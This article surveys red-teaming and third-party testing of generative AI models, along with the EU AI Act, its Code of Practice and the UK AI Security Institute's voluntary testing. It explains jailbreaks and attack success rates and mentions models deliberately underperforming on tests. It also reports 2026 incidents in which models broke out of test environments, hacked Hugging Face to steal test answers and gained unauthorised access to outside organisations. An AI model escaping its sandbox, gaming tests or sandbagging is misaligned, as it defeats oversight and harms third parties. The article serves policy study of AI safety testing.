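# Rules for red-teaming and third-party testing of generative AI models, and how the results are reported

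## What red-teaming and third-party testing are

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request, and some of what they can produce is dangerous, illegal or abusive. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make such a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Laws often call it adversarial testing. Third-party testing is testing by anyone other than the developer, such as a government institute, a contracted firm or an independent researcher. The two overlap, but a company can red-team its own model, and an outsider can run routine tests that aren't adversarial. Since 2023, governments in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have asked for both, especially from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

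### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" goes back to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, kept the colours and used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the practice to computing by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the vulnerabilities that needed repair.

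*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might exploit the technology, suggested red-teaming AI as well. Microsoft set up an AI red team that year. At first it looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The term took on a wider meaning after chatbots arrived. A conventional red team tries to break into a computer system, to steal a file or take over a server, while one working on a chatbot often just tries to get the model to write something it should not. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that the resulting list of harms (hate speech, graphic violence, self-harm, child abuse) looks much like the one social media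 moderators use.

The wider meaning is also vaguer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found that they differed in their goals, their testers and what they made public. Some security specialists want to bring the practice closer to its origins. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming should be treated as a branch of cyber red-teaming, partly so that testers also examine the ordinary software around the model. A rule that requires "red-teaming" without specifying what it involves lets the developer choose among quite different activities.

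### How it differs from a benchmark and from an audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, so different models' scores can be compared. But it covers only the harms its makers already had in mind, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming is different from benchmarking. Their team also looks for harms that nobody has yet written questions about, such as what a scammer might do with an unusually persuasive model.

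Feffer and colleagues found that testers short of time used that freedom to keep returning to topics where harmful output came easily, which could leave harder topics untested. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe a model is, and finding none is weak evidence that it is safe. Teams also collect adversarial prompts from red-teaming into datasets and run them on later models as a benchmark. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who build or reuse such datasets, and concludes that what counts as harm in them depends on choices their makers rarely document.

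An audit is an outside check on whether a developer did what its own policies or the law require. It examines the company more than the model. An auditor might never prompt the model, and might instead ask for records showing that the promised tests were run on the version customers later received. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) said that auditing requires deep access to non-public information, and judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The closest they found was work such as METR's review of a risk report that the developer Anthropic had written about its own model. METR is a non-profit evaluator.

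Confusing red-teaming with an audit can do harm, because staff who believe they are being audited may share less about possible weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit". A good test result also does not certify that a model is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considered the science too young for such certification.

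### Three kinds of test

**Capability tests** measure whether a model can do a dangerous thing. In one common format, testers hide a string of text in a computer system and see whether the model can hack in and find it. In another, they give people a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and compare those who have the model's help with those who have only a search engine. Testers can't learn what a model knows if it refuses to answer, so UK AISI wants a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off the filters around it. Testers also try to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training, which the field calls elicitation. Customers never see the helpful-only version, but its abilities matter to them because they show what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed.

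**Safeguard tests** measure whether a model's safeguards fail. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the tester keeps the goal, changes the form of the request and checks whether the chatbot now answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it depends heavily on what the testers count as an attempt and as a success.

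**Content tests** measure whether the model produces illegal or abusive material, often in reply to a plain request. A tester might ask for a joke that demeans a religious group, then compare the reply with a written definition of hate speech. The output is itself the harm, so a model that fails a test for sexual images of children has made an illegal picture.

The difference between a content test and a safeguard test shows up well in Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a report from an industry and research consortium. They took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and put them to eight models, first plainly and then in the disguise of known jailbreaks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The first number is a content result. The rise of 7.57 percentage points, which they call the resilience gap, describes the safeguards:

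resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Three of the five larger models produced *fewer* unsafe replies under attack. This may be because their safeguards were robust, because they failed to interpret the disguised request, or because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of content. A model that refused every request would pass both tests but be useless.

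Developers typically assess a model's capabilities before its safeguards, according to their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025). The reasoning is that a model without dangerous capabilities needs less protection than one that could help a novice make a weapon.

### Who tests, and how far they can see in

Most people able to do expert red-teaming at scale work for the developers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Employees know the system and can test it early. But Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Developers bring in outsiders when needed. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic once hired several hundred crowdworkers and told them to "make the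 AI behave badly". Developers also use other language models to generate attacks.

Government institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can draw on national-security knowledge that private testers lack. Non-profits and firms such as METR and Apollo Research test under agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues see a possible conflict of interest in these agreements, because the evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Independent researchers need no agreement, but they can generally test only what is available to the public. Members of the public occasionally take part too. In autumn 2024, the US standards agency NIST ran a pilot in which 457 participants tried, among other things, to get a meal-planning assistant to give harmful advice about food.

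What a tester can find depends a good deal on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access roughly as follows.

| Access | What the tester can do | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Use the released model as a customer does | Safeguards can hide its real ability, and any warning comes after release |
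| Black-box, before release | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | No amount of sampling covers all possible inputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each next word, and train the model further on chosen data | The tester may be able to work out trade secrets |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and examine the filters separately | A leak or theft would do the most damage |

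A tester can have a helpful-only version of a model without deeper access, and so see only prompts and answers. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy of them can run and change the model without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. For other models, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes an intermediate "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy it.

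Actual practice falls well short of what the table describes. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025. Evaluators also have little time. Anthropic gave outside evaluators at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones.

### Who gets the results

Results can stay with the developer, go to a regulator in confidence, or be published, and different parts of one report can be handled differently. For tests of biological risk, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the research question, the general method and the main findings, but sharing detailed threat scenarios only with trusted experts and agencies. Details of a specific exploitable weakness go only to the few who can act on them, at least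 until the developer has fixed it or a set period, perhaps twelve months, has passed.

Such sorting is done because details that help developers and customers can also help attackers, a conflict that affects every rule on the subject. If a report names a model, gives the exact wording of a jailbreak and states how often it worked, the developer can reproduce and fix the failure, and rival developers can check their own models for it. A hospital choosing between two products can learn which one is weaker. But an attacker can also copy the wording and use it right away.

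Computer security has faced this problem for decades. Its usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies that tradition to AI and warns against relying on secrecy for protection. Secrecy also slows defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language software came without usable code. Defenders therefore have to rebuild an attack before they can guard against it, and attackers may benefit from the delay.

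The compromise depends on a fix, though, which is less certain with AI models. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models at once, and nobody can take back an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Developers can also train on published test prompts and raise a model's scores without making it more robust.

Anthropic once released all 38,961 attacks from an early red-teaming exercise. Maple and colleagues, in 2026, released none of their prompts and did not say which jailbreaks they had used, though authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. They gave each model an overall grade but reported results for each hazard only as an average across all eight models. A buyer can learn that a model weakened under attack, but not whether it did so on weapons or on defamation. They withheld these more detailed results partly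 because publishing them could be dangerous and partly because the figures were too unreliable, with only 24 base requests per hazard and an automated marker that made too many mistakes. For child sexual exploitation, experts in the field advised that figures for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and the consortium expects to release them once it can attach margins of error. It expects to keep publishing only averages for weapons of mass harm. How much to publish seems to depend on the hazard as well as the level of detail, so a single disclosure rule would probably be wrong for some hazards.

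### Laws, codes, agreements and guidance

The rules on testing differ in what happens to a developer that ignores them. Authorities can penalise a developer that breaches a binding law, such as the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. Under a voluntary agreement, like those that give UK AISI early access to models, a developer promises cooperation that it can later withdraw, and the terms are often unpublished. Technical guidance, such as NIST's catalogue of generative AI risks and suggested responses, explains how to do the work. It carries no penalty of its own, but a law or government contract can make it mandatory by referring to it.

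## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

One clause of the EU AI Act, in *Article 55*, has required red-teaming since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must do this to identify and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most advanced models make possible. The clause sets no pass mark and no minimum number of testers or hours, and it doesn't mention outside testers.

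The EU AI Act mentions external testing in Recital 114. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that guide how courts read it but create no duties of their own. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, with adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A developer could therefore satisfy the Act's wording by using only its own staff. The stricter rules on external testers come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

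### Which models, and what developers must write down

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. The part of the Code for these models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

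The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. This exclusion drew little attention until the summer of 2026, when models broke out of their developers' test environments.

Covered developers must keep technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex XI of the EU AI Act. It must describe in detail how the developer evaluated the model and what it found, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. "Where applicable", it must also describe the measures for internal or external adversarial testing. The Annex doesn't require an attack success rate or any other particular figure, so two developers could both comply with records that can't be compared. The Commission can demand these documents, but the public has no right to them under this provision.

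### When the Code requires tests

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Code's safety chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety framework, a standing document that states which risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it acts. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the rules, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

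The signatory then tests the model at two levels of effort. It runs the lighter tests, which are often automated, throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger might be reaching a certain amount of training compute, reaching a stage of development or giving more users access. These tests need not meet the Code's detailed quality standards.

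A signatory must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the process. It must also repeat the full assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models on the market, it must repeat the assessment at least every six months. It can skip the six-monthly assessment if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month, and it can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

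Every full assessment must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Child abuse imagery, non-consensual intimate images and hateful content appear only in a longer list of examples that signatories must draw on when looking for other risks. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Cheap image generators can already produce much of this material, so a signatory could reasonably conclude that it falls outside the chapter. The Code therefore mainly covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, and only weakly covers tests for harmful content.

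### What counts as a good test

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's text sets the standards for a full assessment. Signatories must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. They must also run open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. Red-teaming is one of the chapter's example methods, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

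The Code requires test results to have internal validity (the test accurately measures what it sets out to measure), external validity (the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the test). For internal validity, it suggests large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and a check that the test questions haven't leaked into the training data.

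Testers must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities (elicitation) as the attackers in the relevant scenario would. For example, if the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group that would train the model further, testing it with a few typed prompts is not enough. Testers must also give the model the tools and surrounding software that customers are likely to give it, and minimise the risk that it deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming when it recognises a test.

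Safeguard tests must include adversarial attacks, such as jailbreaks or further training meant to remove the safeguards. More testing is required the more the decision to release a model relies on its safeguards, so a model without dangerous abilities needs little. Testers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them and how likely they are to weaken later. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate.

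The Code of Practice also sets out the expertise and resources testers need. They should have qualifications such as a relevant doctorate, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. They should get the model's written reasoning and internal signals where appropriate, and a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They also need enough computing power and engineering help to tell whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or a software bug. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, compared with the week at most that outside testers got with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

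### The duty to bring in outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers, unless an exemption applies. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called for "sufficient" independent expert testing before deployment, which left companies room to argue about what was sufficient. The final version requires external evaluators for each systemic risk, sets out who qualifies, and entitles them to the same adequate time, access and resources as internal teams. A signatory may go without them only if it meets one of two exemptions.

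Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and, if they will see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. They must be independent of the signatory in finances, operations and management. The Code doesn't specify whether a fee for the test counts as financial dependence, but it mentions contracts and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to protect evaluators' judgement. Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This stops a developer from watching a test in progress and patching only the weaknesses it sees.

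A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be one that the company knows well, that it has no good reason to think dangerous, and that has either been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- It raises no materially different scenario for harm.
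- It scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin.
- It has no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

This saves a developer from repeating the same tests on every small variant. But a model released before July 2025 can be the reference even if it never had an outside evaluation. The benchmarks also measure what a model can do, not how well it resists a jailbreak. The third condition covers safeguards only where a difference is known, which gives a company little reason to look for one. If the reference later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to carry out everything it skipped.

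The other exemption applies when the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could apply often in a field with few qualified evaluators.

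### Researchers after release

Once customers have the model, the Code also requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its written reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they may set stricter conditions for the less protected version. Models that qualify as similarly safe are again exempt.

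Signatories promise not to sue these evaluators or cut off their access because of their testing or what they publish. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

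The promise seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account would need a safe harbour outside the Code. The six-week limit prevents a company from indefinitely withholding a finding it dislikes, while giving it time to repair the safeguard before attackers can read about the weakness.

### Who sees the results

The main record is the Model Report, a confidential safety report that each signatory sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the risks, how testers ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how much time and access they had. The company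 also adds at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Officials can use these examples to check whether a reply that the company marked as a refusal was one.

The company must also include reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish them. If the company used no outside evaluator, it must show that it qualified for an exemption.

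| Recipient | What the company provides | Deadline | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Safety framework | Five business days after the company approves it | Nothing |
| AI Office | Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only what national security law requires |
| AI Office | Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after release | No exceptions listed |
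| Public | Summaries of the framework and the Model Report | None given | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The Office doesn't approve a model before release. It may receive the full report only on the day the model goes on sale, or three weeks later if it believes the company is acting in good faith.

The public gets much less information. A signatory must publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it need not publish one for a similarly safe model. The summary of a Model Report must contain high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but it need not include attack success rates, the names of the evaluators or how long they had. A company can therefore withhold even facts that would hardly help an attacker, such as that outsiders had only five days to test a model. Many developers publish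 more in their system cards, and some US states now have their own transparency laws.

### One model through the process

A hypothetical company, Fjord, is training a model with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, three times the threshold. It signs the Code and notifies the Commission. It approves its safety framework by the end of week 4 and sends the Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, Fjord commits to running a light test each time the training compute doubles. In week 7, one of these tests suggests that the model is much better at biology and hacking than its predecessor, so Fjord can't treat it as similarly safe.

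Fjord opens a public call for evaluators for 20 business days. A qualified security firm applies, but no suitable biology evaluator does. Fjord brings in the firm for cyber risk. For biological risk, it relies on the second exemption and has to allow a wider margin for error. Its own staff test the model with 200 harmful hacking requests written as jailbreaks, and the safeguards fail on 3 (1.5%). The security firm then spends four weeks on the same 200 requests, works harder on each one and gets through on 18 (9%).

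The Code doesn't specify what percentage is too high, so Fjord has to use the limit in its own framework, say 5%. Because 9% is above that limit, Fjord adds a filter and asks the firm to test again. This time 4 requests get through, or 2%, and Fjord decides the risk is acceptable and releases the model in week 20.

The Office receives both sets of figures, the random samples, the firm's report and an explanation of the failed search for a biologist. In the public summary, Fjord might say only that an outside evaluator tested the cyber safeguards and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In week 30, a researcher with access finds a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Fjord can normally delay publication of the finding until week 36. If Fjord's case for release depended on the filter that the jailbreak defeats, it must carry out a new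 full assessment and update its Model Report. Otherwise, the next update is due around week 46.

Later, Fjord releases a smaller version that scores lower on every benchmark. If Fjord judges this version similarly safe, it must still produce a Model Report, but it doesn't have to use outside evaluators, give researchers free access or publish a summary.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

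The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is the best-known company that refused to sign. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the large open-weight model Kimi K3, wasn't on the list either.

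Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey Article 55, which requires them to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. They could cite Recital 114 to argue that thorough internal red-teaming is enough, and the Commission could reply that it isn't for a model as capable as theirs. Neither Article 55 nor Recital 114 settles the question. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. A company that doesn't sign therefore keeps its freedom over how to test but has to justify more of its choices.

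### What the AI Office can do

No one could enforce the duties for their first year, until the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The AI Office can start by asking a company for documents. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the company risks a fine if its answers are incorrect or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* lets the Office appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API (the interface software uses to reach it) or by other means, including source code.

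The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, covers that access in much more detail. The access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. This may limit the choice of experts, since the market for evaluators is small and much of the best experience comes from working with developers. The developer can object to an expert only on the grounds the rules set out, such as a lack of independence.

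If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order a company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and the company must first get at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the company appears at first sight to have broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage.

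The AI Office states in its published guidance that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these don't resolve its concerns, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. This approach suits a young field in which officials and companies are still learning what a good test looks like. It also means that outsiders may never find out what a company had to correct.

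Staffing limits how much the Office can check. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, while the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has since been recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after Anthropic granted it access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

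### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", but the lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more complex than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received a request, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, though the Commission didn't publish the list.

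Two incidents from the summer then drew most of the attention. In one, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. In the other, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models. By mid-October the Office had asked both companies about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

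According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Office was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). These would be the first such cases, so no developer had yet faced a fine under these rules.

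Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers incidents in which a model escapes during internal tests. The Huxiu commentary argues that the Act's testing duties begin only when a model goes on the market, which would leave a gap for these incidents. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code also calls for signatories to manage risk before release. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, whose definition excludes prototypes. If the gap is real, the tests that the Act requires could cause the harm it aims to prevent, and no one would be clearly answerable for it under the Act.

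### Too burdensome, or too easy to escape?

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit on outside testing, which the Code makes compulsory and Recital 114 presents as one option. Companies must also repeat full assessments of their leading models twice a year, keep records for ten years and let outsiders use versions with few safeguards, which is a security risk. If hundreds of models pass the compute threshold, these requirements will burden firms that are far from the frontier.

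Several provisions soften this. A signatory can reuse old assessments, claim the similarly-safe exemption for less capable models, impose tighter security on access to unprotected versions and submit its Model Report late. Small firms can write shorter reports and ask the Office for help finding evaluators. Signing is also voluntary, though this helps less than it appears to because the Commission plans to question non-signatories more closely. The threshold seems to be the most serious problem, and the Commission can fix it without changing the testing rules.

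Critics on the other side think the Code leaves too much to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they needn't disclose these as decisions. Fjord set its limit at 5%, for example, but another company could have chosen 10%, released the model without the extra filter and still followed its own framework. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and says the EU therefore needs to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

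Defenders can answer that fixed numbers would soon be out of date. If a rule written in 2025 had required 100 hours of jailbreaking, for example, that might now be far too little for one model and pointless for another. Companies also have to justify their limits to the Office, which can ask for more samples and run the tests again. That answer is convincing only if the Office uses these powers, and 36 people can't re-test many models. The criticism that the Code is too easy to escape therefore seems the stronger of the two, at least for safeguard tests, where the result depends so much on how hard the tester tried.

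As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices developers make, which would let people compare those choices without dictating any of them. It would place little burden on companies and give attackers almost no help. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

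## Voluntary testing by the UK AI Security Institute

No British law requires developers to test their models or to let the government test them, so the UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent. Even so, it had tested over 30 models from leading companies by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026).

### How the institute gained access

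In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading developers backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. The institute opened that month under the name AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

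The Bletchley plan set no penalty for companies that didn't take part, and some apparently didn't. In 2024 Computer Weekly relayed Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. Short of legislation, publicity was about the only way to put pressure on developers, and that May a committee of MPs responded by urging the next government to name any that didn't submit their models, according to a statement carried by Wired-Gov.

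The same month, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

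The Seoul text is weaker on outside testing. Companies should "consider" results from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies that those governments think appropriate. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic's home government is the United States, so the commitments give Britain no claim of its own to test their models, which became important in September 2026.

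Britain instead gets access to models through separate agreements with companies and with other governments. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts, includes an April 2024 agreement with its US counterpart to test models jointly. It also lists their joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before the models' release later that year. The institute signed a wider research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. The institute can test open-weight models without an agreement. In July 2026, it and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

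Developers who volunteer for testing benefit from the institute's national-security knowledge and from private reports of weaknesses, which they can then fix. The institute also has money and staff that few other evaluators can match. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, it recruited early leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

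It is hard to judge from ministers' statements how complete the institute's access has been. In May 2026, a minister told the Commons that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they released models, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. Engaging with a company could mean much less than testing its model. Narayan was more specific in July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He told MPs that the institute received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, a list that leaves out Meta and xAI.

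### How a test runs

The institute picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It then looks at four areas: help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; the ability to act without supervision; and safeguards.

In 2024 UK AISI described three tiers of testing. The first is a set of automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If the model does markedly better than its predecessors in a worrying area, testers move to the second tier and spend another week or two testing it by hand. They develop new attacks, try harder to draw out the model's abilities and read individual conversations to see why it succeeded or failed. A big jump in ability, or an alarming result at the second tier, leads to the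 third, which is several weeks of full red-teaming by specialists and perhaps a study of how much the model helps human volunteers.

Suppose a new model answers 70% of a set of difficult chemistry questions when the previous best managed 50%. That result alone wouldn't show that the model could help a poisoner, since answering questions is unlike working in a laboratory, but it would justify giving a chemist a week to find out. The danger is that a quick test misses an ability and nobody looks further. The institute acknowledged that it didn't yet know when a reassuring result at a lower tier could replace testing at a higher one, and it called the tiers an ideal that it was still working towards.

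The institute's specialists use two kinds of red-teaming. In one, an expert asks the model for help with set steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. In the other, the expert gives the model a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explores how far it gets. The experts usually try each scenario only once, which can reveal a great deal about one conversation but is a poor basis for calculating percentages.

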